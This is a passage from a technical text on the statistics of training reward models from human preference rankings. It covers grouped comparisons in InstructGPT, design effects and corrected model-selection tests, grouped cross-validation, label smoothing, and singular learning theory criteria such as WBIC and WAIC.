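The two-probe example assumed 1,000 independent texts. Preference comparisons are rarely independent, because people often rank several answers to one prompt, which takes less time than reading a new prompt for every comparison. OpenAI gathered its data this way for InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 language models trained on human feedback to follow instructions. The reward model over-fitted within a single pass through the comparisons, and OpenAI fixed this by changing how it grouped them.

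Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the procedure. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ answers implies $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine, so about 33,000 training prompts produced roughly ten times as many pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model over-fitted in one pass. They then kept all of a prompt's pairs in the same batch (the set of examples behind one update of the weights) and averaged their losses:

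$$\mathcal{L}_x(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{(c,r)} \log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

The sum runs over all the pairs from prompt $x$. With this change the over-fitting stopped, and validation accuracy and loss improved. Ouyang and colleagues call the improvement large but give no figures for it. They had split their data by user, so the gain can't come from the same user's prompts appearing in both training and validation. Training also took less compute, since the network processes each answer once instead of once for every pair that contains it.

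### Why batching worked

Ouyang and colleagues offer two explanations for the over-fitting. In the main text, they cite the strong correlation between comparisons from one labelling task. In a footnote, they cite repetition. Each answer belongs to $K-1$ pairs, so with nine answers, each can contribute to eight separate updates in a single shuffled pass. The reward model tended to over-fit whenever it saw data more than once.

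Repetition explains better than correlation why batching a prompt's pairs together reduces over-fitting. Averaging the pairs doesn't make them any less correlated. If every prompt has nine answers, the batched loss and the shuffled loss are the same function when averaged over the whole dataset, so they have the same minimum, but batched training makes far fewer updates. One pass over the 33,207 training prompts takes about 520 updates with 64 prompts per batch, compared with about 18,700 for shuffled training with 64 pairs per batch. Batching therefore works much like stopping early, which is one of the ways to limit capacity. The pairs are still correlated, so computing AIC from them as if they were independent would still give the wrong answer.

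The change also altered the weighting. Without it, as Lambert points out, a prompt with more answers contributes more to the total loss because it generates more pairs. A prompt with nine answers would count six times as much as one with four. No published comparison separates the effect of the new weighting from the effect of making fewer updates.

The researchers used a single reward model with 6 billion parameters for reasons of stability and computation, not over-fitting. A model with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower validation loss, but its training was less stable, which made it a poor starting point for the value function (a network that predicts future reward during reinforcement learning). It also needed far more computation. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter model led to equally good chatbots.

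### Nine answers, eight score differences

The 36 pairs from a nine-answer ranking contain much less information than 36 separate judgements. If the labeller puts A above B and B above C, then A is above C, so the third comparison adds nothing. Only differences between scores affect the loss, so nine answers have eight free score differences. Thirty-six unrelated yes-or-no judgements could carry 36 bits. A labeller can put nine answers in only 9! = 362,880 orders, so one ranking carries at most $\log_2(9!) \approx 18.5$ bits.

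A developer can avoid counting redundant pairs by treating the whole ranking as one example. Lambert describes a loss of this kind, based on the Plackett-Luce model and used for the Starling chatbots. It supposes that the labeller picks the best of the nine answers, then the best of the remaining eight, and so on:

$$P(\text{ranking}) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j}}$$

Here $r_k$ is the score of the answer in place $k$. With two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry model. When all nine scores are equal, the loss for the ranking is $\ln(9!) = 12.8$, but the 36 pairwise losses add up to 25.0, so the pairwise sum counts the same ranking about twice. The ranking loss removes the redundancy within one ranking, but it doesn't correct for one labeller's habits affecting hundreds of rankings.

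### Shared prompts and correlated errors

Examples from one prompt can be alike in two ways, and they cause trouble only in combination. Take a probe with one feature. Let $x_i$ be the value of the feature for text $i$, measured from its average, and let $e_i$ be the error, meaning the label (1 or 0) minus the correct probability for that text under the model. Text $i$ then adds $x_i e_i$ to the gradient for the feature's weight, and the uncertainty in the fitted weight depends on how much the sum of these terms varies. If the texts are independent, the variance of the sum for $m$ texts is $m$ times the variance for one. If they come from the same prompt, and features and errors are unrelated to each other, it is larger by the factor

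$$D = 1 + (m-1)\,\rho_x\,\rho_e$$

where $\rho_x$ is the correlation between the feature values of two texts from the same prompt and $\rho_e$ the correlation between their errors. Survey statisticians call such a factor a design effect, a term that Leslie Kish made standard in the 1960s for samples that interview several people in each village. Dividing the number of examples by $D$ gives the effective sample size.

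Because the two correlations multiply, shared prompts alone do not invalidate a test. Suppose ten people each label a different text on the same topic, and their errors are independent. The texts resemble each other, so $\rho_x$ is high, but $\rho_e$ is zero and $D$ is 1. The likelihood-ratio test, AIC and BIC then work as usual. They become unreliable when the errors are correlated too, for example when an ambiguous prompt leads one person to mislabel all ten texts in the same direction. Errors can also be correlated when people label independently, if the model is too simple to capture something the ten texts have in common.

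Correlated errors also don't distort the estimate of a feature's weight if the feature has no correlation within prompts, as when a developer randomises which of two answers appears first on the screen.

Pairs that share an answer have correlated features and correlated errors. Suppose the only source of error is some quality of each answer that the reward model misses. In a linear approximation, two pairs with one answer in common then have a feature correlation of ½ and an error correlation of ½, so the product is ¼. Swapping the order within a pair reverses both signs and leaves the product unchanged. In a nine-answer ranking, each pair shares an answer with 14 of the other 35 pairs. The factor is therefore $1 + 14 \times \tfrac14 = 4.5$, and $36/4.5 = 8$, which is the number of free score differences.

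The product formula can understate the dependence between pairs that share only a prompt. In the earlier example, a reward model gives length a single weight, but labellers want long answers to some prompts and short answers to others. All the pairs from the same prompt therefore push that weight in the same direction, up or down depending on the prompt. But the order within each pair is arbitrary, so the length differences may be uncorrelated. The developer then has to measure the correlation of the products $x_i e_i$ directly and use it in place of $\rho_x\rho_e$.

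### The two probes again, with ten texts per prompt

Suppose the 1,000 texts in the two-probe example came from 100 prompts, ten from each, with a feature correlation of 0.6 and an error correlation of 0.5. The factor is $1 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.7$, and the effective sample size is about 270. Dividing the likelihood-ratio statistic by the factor reduces it from 100 to 27. With 55 degrees of freedom, the statistic would average 55 by chance alone and the 5 per cent threshold is 73.3, so a value of 27 is no evidence for the quadratic probe.

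Much weaker correlations would be enough to stop the test from rejecting the linear probe. The factor only has to exceed 1.36, and with ten texts per prompt it does so once the product of the two correlations passes about 0.04, or about 0.2 each.

But 27 is oddly low. If the factor were 3.7 for all 55 extra weights and none of them mattered, the uncorrected statistic would average about 204, so 100 would be surprisingly small. In real data, this would be a reason to suspect that the assumed correlations are too high for many of the features, and to estimate the factor from the data.

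Copying the data shows the same mistake in its purest form. Suppose a developer accidentally includes every text twice. The fitted weights don't change, but each log-likelihood doubles, and so does the gap between them. The thresholds barely move:

| Copies of each text | Twice the gain in log-likelihood | AIC threshold | BIC threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 | 380 |
| 2 | 200 | 110 | 418 |
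| 5 | 500 | 110 | 468 |

With two copies of each text, AIC switches to the quadratic probe, and with five, BIC does too, although the developer has learned nothing new. In the formula for $D$, both correlations equal 1 for copies, so $D$ is 2 or 5 and the effective sample size goes back to 1,000. Cross-validation with a random split also fails, because with two copies and ten folds, about 90 per cent of the held-out texts have their other copy in the training part.

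Exact copies are easy to remove, and Ouyang and colleagues filtered out prompts that shared a long opening. Near-copies, such as the redundant pairs in a ranking, are harder to spot because each row looks different.

### Correcting the test

J. N. K. Rao and Alastair Scott worked out how to correct such tests in the early 1980s, for surveys that sample people in clusters. When the extra weights are all zero but the examples are grouped, the likelihood-ratio statistic behaves like

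$$\delta_1 z_1^2 + \delta_2 z_2^2 + \dots + \delta_{55} z_{55}^2$$

where the $z_j$ are independent standard normal variables. Each $\delta_j$ is the design effect in one direction of weight space: the true variance of the estimate divided by the variance that independence would imply. If the examples are independent and the smaller model is correct, every $\delta_j$ is 1 and the sum follows the usual chi-square distribution.

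The simple Rao-Scott correction divides the statistic by the average $\delta$, which is how 100 became 27. This works well if the design effects are similar. Suppose instead that 5 directions have a design effect $\delta_j$ of 10 and the other 50 have a $\delta_j$ of 1. The average is 1.82, and the simple correction raises the threshold for the original statistic from 73.3 to about 133. But a few large terms dominate the sum, which makes it more variable than a scaled chi-square with 55 degrees of freedom. A refined version also reduces the degrees of freedom, here to about 18, and raises the threshold to about 160.

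Both versions require the developer to know which examples belong to the same group and to estimate the $\delta_j$ from differences between groups. The average of the $\delta_j$ is fairly stable, but 100 prompts give only rough estimates of 55 individual values.

### Correcting AIC and BIC

Kei Takeuchi proposed a more general penalty than AIC's in 1976:

$$\text{TIC} = -2\ell + 2\,\mathrm{tr}(H^{-1}J)$$

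$H$ measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak, and $J$ measures how much the gradient varies from sample to sample. If the examples are independent and the model is close to the truth, the two matrices are about equal, so the trace is the number of parameters $k$ and TIC is the same as AIC. For grouped data, the developer first adds up the gradients (statisticians call them scores, which have nothing to do with reward scores) within each group and then computes

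$$J = \sum_g s_g s_g^\top, \qquad s_g = \sum_{i \in g} s_i$$

where $s_i$ is the gradient of the log-probability of example $i$'s label. The summing lets correlations within a group show up in the penalty. If errors in the same group point the same way, $s_g$ is large. If they cancel, it is small.

The copied data make a good check. Two copies double $H$, but they also double each group's gradient, so $J$ becomes four times as large and the trace doubles. The penalty for the quadratic terms rises from 110 to about 220 and the gain is 200, so the linear probe is still preferred by the same proportion. With five copies, the penalty is about 550 and the gain is 500. In the regrouped example, a factor of 3.7 in every direction would raise the penalty to about 407, far above the gain of 100.

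Takeuchi's penalty requires estimating the matrix $J$, which has 2,211 distinct entries for the quadratic probe and 8.4 million for a linear probe on 4,096 activations. With few groups the estimate is noisy, and it is usually too small because fitting the weights has already shrunk the errors. The penalty therefore suits small probes with many groups and is least reliable for probes with more weights than groups.

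BIC has no equally standard correction. Using the effective sample size in the logarithm isn't enough, because the log-likelihoods also need to be scaled down by the same factor as the sample size. With five copies, changing 5,000 to 1,000 in the logarithm alone lowers the threshold to 380 but leaves the gain at 500, so BIC still picks the quadratic probe.

### Grouped cross-validation

Grouped cross-validation does not need these matrices, because it keeps all examples from one source in the same fold. For the regrouped example, each of ten folds would hold out ten prompts with all their texts. The average held-out loss then estimates how well a probe does on new prompts, whatever the correlations are.

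A random split would hold out about one of each prompt's ten texts and train on the rest, so a probe could score well by repeating an error that all ten labels share. The quadratic probe has 55 more weights than the linear one for learning such errors, and only 100 prompts to tell apart. Random cross-validation would therefore favour the quadratic probe for learning errors that don't recur on other prompts, which is over-fitting if the probe is meant for new prompts.

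The number of groups also limits precision. In the original example, the difference between the two probes' held-out losses had a standard error of about 0.01. If those differences correlate at 0.3 within prompts, the standard error rises to about 0.019, more than twice the expected difference of 0.008. A developer who reports the smaller standard error will often conclude that one probe is clearly better when the evidence doesn't support that.

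Grouping by both prompt and annotator wastes labels. Suppose 20 annotators each label the same 100 texts, one from each prompt, giving 2,000 labels. To score a probe on new prompts and new annotators together, the developer might hold out 10 prompts and 2 annotators. That leaves 1,620 labels for training and 20 for scoring. The other 360 can't be used in that fold because each involves a held-out prompt or a held-out annotator, but not both.

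Ouyang and colleagues ran a grouped cross-validation by labeller. They divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested on the fifth, repeating this with three random seeds. The models correctly predicted 69.6 per cent of the preferences of new labellers, against 72.4 per cent for the labellers they had trained on. This loss of 2.8 points is small, given that the labellers agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time. It is reassuring about how well the models generalise to people like these contractors, all of whom had passed the same screening test. The researchers used the experiment to check a finished design, but one could use the same procedure to choose an adapter rank or a stopping point, by picking the setting that does best on held-out labellers.

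### Too few groups

A sample with few groups can lead to under-fitting. With a correlation product of 0.3, 100 prompts are worth at most $100/0.3 \approx 333$ independent examples, however many texts each one supplies. Going from ten texts per prompt to a hundred raises the effective sample size from about 270 to about 326, at ten times the labelling cost. Taking one text from each of 1,000 prompts gives an effective sample size of 1,000.

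Suppose the quadratic pattern is real and worth the 45 points per 1,000 texts that the original example estimated. With independent texts, the unpenalised quadratic probe starts to predict better at about 1,200 texts. With a factor of 3.7, it needs about 4,500 texts, or 450 prompts at ten texts each. Below that number, a correct criterion will usually choose the linear probe and miss a real pattern. This is the right choice for prediction with the data at hand, but a developer who counts only texts may not realise that more prompts are needed to detect the pattern. Shrinking the quadratic weights can also recover part of the benefit with less data.

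Holding out groups that are too broad causes a similar problem. Suppose a writing assistant will serve the same 50 people who labelled its training data, so its reward model should learn their individual tastes. Cross-validation that holds out whole people doesn't measure how well the model has learned any one person's taste, so it can lead to choosing a model too simple to serve them.

### Answers that labellers rarely compare

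Over-fitting can occur even without correlated errors. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, trace it to answers that appear in very few comparisons. They simplify the problem to a handful of answers, each with its own freely adjustable score. In their example, three answers have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Labellers compare answer 1 with answer 2 a thousand times, but with answer 3 only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, answer 1 wins that single comparison with probability 0.73. Answer 3 appears in no other comparison, so maximum likelihood pushes the difference between the two scores to infinity, in favour of whichever answer won. There is therefore a 27 per cent chance that answer 3, with a true reward of 0, is ranked infinitely far above the best answer. Probes with too many weights have the same separation problem, but here it affects only one answer.

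Their theorem extends the example to any number of comparisons $n$ above 500. For each such $n$, there is a three-answer problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the rewards fitted by maximum likelihood have an arbitrarily larger loss on new comparisons than the true rewards. In the proof, each comparison has probability $1/n$ of being between answers 1 and 3. Exactly one such comparison occurs about 37 per cent of the time, and the wrong answer wins it 27 per cent of the time, so both happen about 10 per cent of the time. In those cases, a language model trained without limit on the learned reward would always give answer 3.

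Zhu and colleagues call this the root cause of over-fitting in reward models, though they acknowledge that bias in the preference data may also contribute. Their claim is broader than the theorem, which assumes that each answer has its own separate score and that training reaches the minimum of the loss. A real reward model computes every score from the same weights, so what it learns about one answer carries over to similar ones, and developers usually stop training long before the minimum.

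A second theorem helps to explain why stopping early works. If all scores start out equal, then after one gradient step the difference between two answers' scores is

$$\hat r(a) - \hat r(a') = \alpha\,\big[(n_+(a) - n_-(a)) - (n_+(a') - n_-(a'))\big]$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ count an answer's wins and losses and $\alpha$ is the step size. In the example, answer 1 typically wins 731 of its thousand comparisons with answer 2. If it then loses to answer 3, its total is +461, against +1 for answer 3 and −462 for answer 2. The best answer stays on top because a single comparison can move a score by only one unit. But answers 2 and 3, which are equally bad, end up far apart just because labellers saw one of them more often. One step finds the best answer here and gets the distances wrong. It is also a much shorter run than one pass in practice, which for InstructGPT was about 520 steps.

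### Smoothing the labels

Zhu and colleagues propose to keep training but to soften the labels along the way, a method they call iterative data smoothing. After each pass, the algorithm replaces the label $y$ of a comparison by a mixture of its old value and the model's current prediction:

$$y \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,y + \beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(a) - \hat r(a')\big)$$

The label starts at 1 or 0, and $\beta$ sets how fast it moves. When labellers compared a pair many times, the model fits the recorded preferences before the labels have moved far. When they compared a pair only once, the model's prediction stays near one half and the label drifts there too, so training no longer pushes the two scores apart.

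Even with smoothing, training has to stop before it converges. Zhu and colleagues analyse a continuous version of the algorithm whose only resting point is a score difference of zero and a label of one half, so training forever would erase every preference, including the well-supported ones. Their guarantee for frequently compared pairs holds when $\beta$ times the training time is well below 1, so it doesn't cover their neural network experiments, where they set $\beta$ to 0.7 and trained for several passes.

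The experiments still favour the method. The researchers took Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, replaced the human preferences with those of a fixed 6-billion-parameter reward model, and trained smaller reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the new labels. With ordinary training, the test loss began to rise after one or two passes through the data, whereas with smoothing it kept falling until it levelled off. They then trained a chatbot against each reward model and scored it with the fixed model. The scores fell after a few thousand steps for chatbots trained against the ordinary reward models, but kept rising for those trained against the smoothed ones.

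These results also suggest that a flexible reward model can over-fit without correlated label errors. The relabelling used Bradley-Terry probabilities, so the new labels contained no misreadings or tastes shared across comparisons. If the researchers drew each label separately, the errors were independent, and ordinary training still over-fitted after one or two passes. Correlated errors can make over-fitting worse, and the experiment doesn't show how smoothing copes with them in human labels. If an annotator makes the same mistake in hundreds of comparisons, the pattern is frequent enough for the model to learn it before the labels soften.

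The researchers also used validation data at every pass to return to the model's best saved version, because badly softened labels at one stage could damage everything after it.

### Training for one pass

Reward models are usually trained for only one pass, which avoids these complications, and Ouyang and colleagues give direct evidence for this practice. Changing the learning rate by up to 50 per cent made little difference to their reward model, but training for several passes quickly raised the validation loss.

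By contrast, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) report in *A Long Way to Go* that held-out accuracy did not fall significantly when they trained reward models for five passes to study how the models learned. These models had 7 billion parameters and were trained on three datasets: answers to general questions, answers to technical questions, and dialogues. The paper mentions this result in passing, without figures or the held-out loss. For the reward models they actually used, the researchers stopped training when accuracy stopped rising, usually after one or two passes. Some of their altered datasets took longer, so always stopping after one pass would have under-fitted the models trained on them.

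The two findings are compatible, because accuracy and loss measure different things. A reward model that ranks 70 per cent of held-out pairs correctly, with a gap of 1 point between the scores in every pair, has a loss of 0.61. If further training triples every gap without changing any ranking, the model becomes overconfident. Its accuracy stays at 70 per cent, but its loss rises to 0.95, which is worse than the 0.69 of a model that gives all answers the same score.

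That doesn't matter to someone who samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, because they need only the ranking. It can matter in reinforcement learning, where developers usually balance the score against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Tripling all the scores then has the same effect as cutting the penalty to a third, unless the developer rescales them.

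Another result from Singhal and colleagues suggests that their models had memorised little. For each training pair, they averaged the gap in reward between the preferred and rejected answers over passes two to five, and for most pairs it was close to zero. A model that had memorised its labels would show large positive gaps. The large gaps that did appear mostly followed answer length. The models confidently preferred the longer answer, and when they were confidently wrong, people had usually chosen the shorter one. More passes did little harm here, perhaps because the models had found few patterns beyond length.

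One pass also repeats answers more often in some datasets than in others. A shuffled pass over the pairs from nine-answer rankings uses each answer eight times, while five passes over a dataset in which every answer appears in a single pair use each answer five times. A limit on the number of passes therefore allows the most repetition where the rows are most redundant. Performance on held-out prompts is a better guide to when to stop, measured by loss if the size of the scores will matter and by accuracy if only their order will.

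Even stopping when held-out loss begins to rise can end training too soon. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT's initial models on answers written by people, held-out loss began to rise after one pass through the data. Ouyang and colleagues still trained for 16 passes, because the reward model's scores and people's ratings of the models' answers kept improving.

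## Counting the parameters of a fine-tuned reward model

Stopping early limits what a reward model can fit without changing its number of parameters. AIC and BIC penalize that number, so they can rule out a large reward model before anyone trains it. Suppose a developer has 100,000 independent comparisons. A model that guesses gives every recorded choice a probability of one half, so its log-likelihood is $-100{,}000 \ln 2 \approx -69{,}315$. The log-likelihood can't exceed zero, so fitting the data better than guessing can lower AIC by at most 138,629, while 7 billion trained parameters raise it by 14 billion. Guessing would therefore have a lower, and so better, AIC than a model of that size even if the model predicted every preference with certainty.

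The ceiling restricts much smaller models too. AIC can't favour any model with more than 69,314 parameters over guessing. BIC's penalty is $\ln 100{,}000 \approx 11.5$ per parameter, so its limit is 12,041. Low-rank adapters lie between a linear head and the full network. An adapter of rank $r$ on a matrix with $n_1$ rows and $n_2$ columns has $r(n_1+n_2)$ parameters, a count given by Gao and Tan (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Rank Allocation in Low-Rank Adaptation*. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the penalties are:

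| Trained part | Parameters | AIC penalty | BIC penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head on 4,096 features | 4,096 | 8,192 | 47,157 |
| Rank-1 adapter on one matrix | 8,192 | 16,384 | 94,314 |
| Rank-8 adapter on one matrix | 65,536 | 131,072 | 754,511 |
| Rank-8 adapters on 64 matrices | 4.2 million | 8.4 million | 48 million |
| Whole network | 7 billion | 14 billion | 81 billion |

A rank-8 adapter on one matrix is just within AIC's limit, but it would need an average training loss below 0.038 to beat guessing. The criteria depend usefully on how well the model fits only for the head and the smallest adapters.

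BIC can be too strict even for the head. Suppose that in every pair people prefer one answer with probability 0.75, and that the head can express this exactly. With 100,000 comparisons, using the true probabilities instead of guessing at random raises twice the log-likelihood by about 26,000, and fitting the head's 4,096 weights to the sample adds about 4,000 more. The total of 30,000 exceeds AIC's penalty of 8,192 but not BIC's of 47,157. Selecting by BIC would favor random guessing over a head that can express the true probabilities until the developer had about 173,000 comparisons.

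### Many settings, one function

The parameter count is a misleading measure of capacity because different parameter settings can give the same function. An adapter's update is the product $BA$, so doubling every number in $B$ and halving every number in $A$ leaves the update unchanged. If the best update has rank 3 and the adapter has rank 8, five columns of $B$ can be zero. The 20,480 numbers in the matching five rows of $A$ can then take any values without affecting the update.

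Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model regular if every parameter setting gives a different probability distribution and the Fisher information matrix is always positive definite. This matrix measures how quickly the model's predictions change as the parameters change. A model that fails either condition is singular, as neural networks are. AIC and BIC rely on the log-likelihood having a peak that curves downward in every direction. In a singular model the peak is a ridge, or several crossing ridges, and more data doesn't change that. For this reason Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, describe the use of BIC to reject deep networks as a mathematical error.

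BIC is also a large-sample approximation to minus twice the log evidence, and 100,000 comparisons are too few for it when a model has billions of parameters. The evidence is the likelihood averaged over the prior, so by Jensen's inequality, minus the log evidence is at most the prior average of minus the log-likelihood. If reward models drawn at random from the prior have an average loss of 0.8 per comparison, minus twice the log evidence is at most 160,000. BIC is above 80 billion for the 7-billion-parameter model, so it isn't even a rough approximation.

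### Double descent

A penalty that grows with every parameter matches the traditional picture of over-fitting, in which held-out error falls and then rises as capacity grows. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed that the error can fall a second time, a pattern they called double descent, once a model has more than enough parameters to fit its training data exactly.

Linear regression shows how it happens. Take 1,000 examples with independent, normally distributed features and noise of variance 1. Where several sets of weights fit equally well, choose the set with the smallest sum of squares. With $p$ features and $n$ examples, the noise adds an average of $p/(n-p-1)$ to the squared error on new data when $p < n-1$, and $n/(p-n-1)$ when $p > n+1$:

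| Features | Added error |
|---|---|
| 500 | 1.0 |
| 900 | 9.1 |
| 990 | 110 |
| 1,100 | 10.1 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 |

With 1,000 features, exactly one set of weights fits the training data, and those weights usually have to be very large to reproduce the noise. With 10,000 features, many sets fit, and the smallest of them spreads the noise thinly over all the features.

Adding features can also make the model miss more of the signal, which the table does not show. If the signal is spread evenly over 10,000 features, the smallest weights that fit 1,000 examples miss 90 per cent of it. The second descent leads to a good model only when most of the signal lies in the directions along which the features vary most. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues proved in 2020 that the best L2 penalty removes the peak for regressions like this one.

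Double descent makes the parameter count a poor measure of over-fitting, but large reward models can still over-fit. InstructGPT's reward model had nearly 20,000 parameters for each training comparison, and its validation loss still rose when OpenAI trained it for several passes. The second descent is also a poor guide to single-pass training, because a single pass usually ends long before the reward model fits its comparisons exactly.

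### A reward weight with two factors

Sumio Watanabe's replacement for the parameter count addresses the redundancy directly. It is easiest to see in the smallest possible adapter, a product of two numbers. Suppose a reward model has one feature whose weight starts at zero, and the adapter changes that weight to $ab$. In every pair, the first answer has one unit more of the feature than the second. The model then predicts that people prefer the first answer with probability $p = \sigma(ab)$. If the feature makes no difference to people, the true probability is one half, and the model's extra loss per comparison is

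$$K(a,b) \approx \frac{(ab)^2}{8}$$

for small $ab$. This is zero whenever $a$ or $b$ is zero, so the true settings form a cross rather than a point. The Fisher information matrix is

$$p(1-p)\begin{pmatrix} b^2 & ab \\ ab & a^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its determinant is zero everywhere, because only the product affects the predictions.

Watanabe replaces half the parameter count with the learning coefficient $\lambda$. Murfet and colleagues explain that $\lambda$ describes how much of the prior lies close to the truth. The share of the prior with an extra loss below $t$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $t^\lambda$. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are uniformly distributed between -1 and 1. The extra loss is below $t$ when $|ab| < \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon = \sqrt{8t}$. The share of the prior that meets this condition is $\varepsilon(1 + \ln(1/\varepsilon))$, which shrinks like $\sqrt{t}$ apart from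 a logarithmic factor, so $\lambda = 1/2$. If $a$ and $b$ were instead ordinary weights on two unrelated features, the extra loss would be about $(a^2+b^2)/8$. The settings close to the truth would then fill a disc whose area is proportional to $t$, so $\lambda$ would be 1. For $t = 1/100{,}000$, the shares are 5.1 per cent for the product and 0.006 per cent for the two ordinary weights.

The general method is to change coordinates until $K$ is a product of powers $u_1^{2k_1}u_2^{2k_2}\cdots$ and the volume element is proportional to $|u_1^{h_1}u_2^{h_2}\cdots|$. Then

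$$\lambda = \min_j \frac{h_j+1}{2k_j}$$

taken over all the coordinate patches needed to cover the parameter space. The multiplicity $m$ is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that reach this minimum. The product model already has the right form, with $k=1$ and $h=0$ for both parameters, so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$. For two ordinary weights, polar coordinates give $K \propto r^2$ and a volume element $r\,dr\,d\phi$, so $k=1$, $h=1$ and $\lambda = 1$.

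Watanabe gives the resulting expansion of minus the log evidence, which he calls the free energy:

$$F \approx nL_n(w_0) + \lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n$$

Here $L_n(w_0)$ is the average training loss at the best parameter setting for the population. A regular model with $d$ parameters has $\lambda = d/2$ and $m=1$, so the formula gives half of BIC. For the product model with 100,000 comparisons, BIC's penalty is 23.0, while twice the penalty in Watanabe's formula is 6.6. This is less than the 11.5 for a model with one ordinary weight, because the product of two uniformly distributed weights has more prior probability near zero than a single weight does.

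The likelihood-ratio test and AIC also give wrong results here if they use the raw parameter count. The maximum likelihood depends only on the product $ab$, so the test of $ab=0$ has one degree of freedom and a 5 per cent threshold of 3.84 instead of 5.99, and AIC's penalty should be 2 instead of 4. Subtracting redundant parameters doesn't always fix the problem, because maximum likelihood in a singular model can over-fit more than the learning coefficient $\lambda$ would lead a developer to expect. Murfet and colleagues report that $\lambda/n$ is the average extra loss when a developer averages predictions over the posterior (the distribution over parameter settings after seeing the data). The loss is generally higher for a single fitted setting.

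A singular model's learning coefficient is at most half its parameter count if the true distribution is realisable, meaning that some parameter setting reproduces it exactly. No reward model is likely to meet this condition for human preferences.

### What an adapter's rank counts for

Mathematicians know the learning coefficient exactly for a few larger models, including one with the form of an adapter. Liu and Suzuki (2024), in *Learning under Singularity*, reproduce Miki Aoyagi's formula for linear regression with a coefficient matrix $BA$. For a square matrix with $n$ rows, a trained rank $r$ and a true rank $r_0$ no larger than $r$, with $r + r_0$ even, it reduces to

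$$\lambda = \frac{(r+r_0)(4n-r-r_0)}{8}$$

A rank-8 adapter with 4,096 rows has 65,536 parameters. The formula gives an effective count, $2\lambda$, of 65,472 if the true rank is 8, 49,116 if it is 4, and 32,752 if no update is needed. The effective count is therefore about half as large when no update is needed as when the true rank is 8, a difference that no fixed count can reflect.

These figures apply to a regression that observes all 4,096 outputs, whereas a reward model reduces each answer to one score. If every layer after the adapted matrix were linear, the score would be a weighted sum of the 4,096 inputs to that matrix. A rank-1 adapter could produce any such sum, so a rank-8 adapter would add nothing despite having eight times as many parameters, and neither could have more than 4,096 effective parameters. The later layers of a real network are not linear, so higher ranks do add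 capacity, but nobody has a formula for how much.

### WBIC, WAIC and sBIC

The learning coefficient depends on the unknown truth, so a developer can't simply put it into the expansion. Watanabe gets around this with a flattened posterior, which raises the likelihood to the power $\beta = 1/\log n$. His widely applicable Bayesian information criterion is the average total loss over this posterior:

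$$\text{WBIC} = \mathbb{E}_w^{\beta}\big[nL_n(w)\big], \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n}$$

With 100,000 comparisons, $\beta$ is about 0.087, so each comparison has less than a tenth of its normal weight. If the share of the prior with an extra loss below $t$ is proportional to $t^\lambda$, the flattened posterior gives an extra loss of $t$ a density roughly proportional to $t^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta t}$, which is a gamma distribution with mean $\lambda/(n\beta)$. The average total loss, which can be computed without knowing $\lambda$, is therefore higher than the total loss at the best setting by $\lambda/\beta = \lambda\log n$, the leading penalty in the free energy.

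WAIC, the widely applicable information criterion, has the same aim as AIC: it estimates the loss on new examples. On AIC's scale it is

$$\text{WAIC} = -2\sum_i \log \mathbb{E}_w[p(y_i\mid w)] + 2\sum_i \mathrm{Var}_w[\log p(y_i\mid w)]$$

where the averages and variances are over the ordinary posterior and $y_i$ is the label of example $i$. The second sum is the effective number of parameters. If the log-probability of each label varies over the posterior with a standard deviation of 0.1, then 100,000 comparisons contribute 0.01 each and the model has 1,000 effective parameters, whether it has 4,096 or 7 billion in total. In a regular model that contains the truth, the variances add up to about the ordinary count, and WAIC agrees with AIC.

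Mathias Drton and Martyn Plummer's singular BIC, or sBIC, from 2017, uses known learning coefficients instead of sampling. Since the coefficient of a rank-8 model depends on the true rank, sBIC averages over the candidates. Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, sets out the calculation. For each model $i$ and each possible true model $j$ within it, the approximate evidence is

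$$L_{ij} = p(D\mid\hat\theta_i)\,\frac{(\log n)^{m_{ij}-1}}{n^{\lambda_{ij}}}$$

where $D$ is the data and $\hat\theta_i$ the maximum-likelihood estimate. The method weights these values by the posterior probabilities of the true models. Those probabilities depend in turn on the evidence, so Drton and Plummer solve for both together. This suits a sequence of adapter ranks well in principle, but it requires a maximum-likelihood fit and coefficients that nobody has worked out for a language model.

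Liu and Suzuki propose a hybrid criterion that adds $\lambda\log n$ to the training loss of predictions averaged over the posterior. On 400 points from a mixture of two normal distributions, it correctly scored two components better than three by 1.6, compared with only 0.2 for WBIC. When they multiplied $\beta$ by 10, WBIC scored three components better, which they interpret as instability. But that change cuts WBIC's penalty to about a tenth, so the result is a reason to keep Watanabe's setting of $\beta$ rather than to abandon WBIC. Each comparison also used a single small dataset.

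### Estimating the learning coefficient by sampling

The gamma distribution also gives an estimate of $\lambda$. The variance of the total loss over the flattened posterior is about $\lambda/\beta^2$, so Imai multiplies the observed variance by $\beta^2$. He tested this by fitting a mixture of two normal distributions to data from a single normal distribution, where the exact value of $\lambda$ is 0.75. The estimates averaged 0.835 with 50 examples and 0.764 with 1,000, and their standard deviation was about 0.14 in both cases.

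More data reduces the error very slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\log n}$. A developer with 1,000 examples would need $1{,}000^4$, or a trillion, to halve it. Averaging estimates from many simulated datasets works better, but it requires a known process that can generate them.

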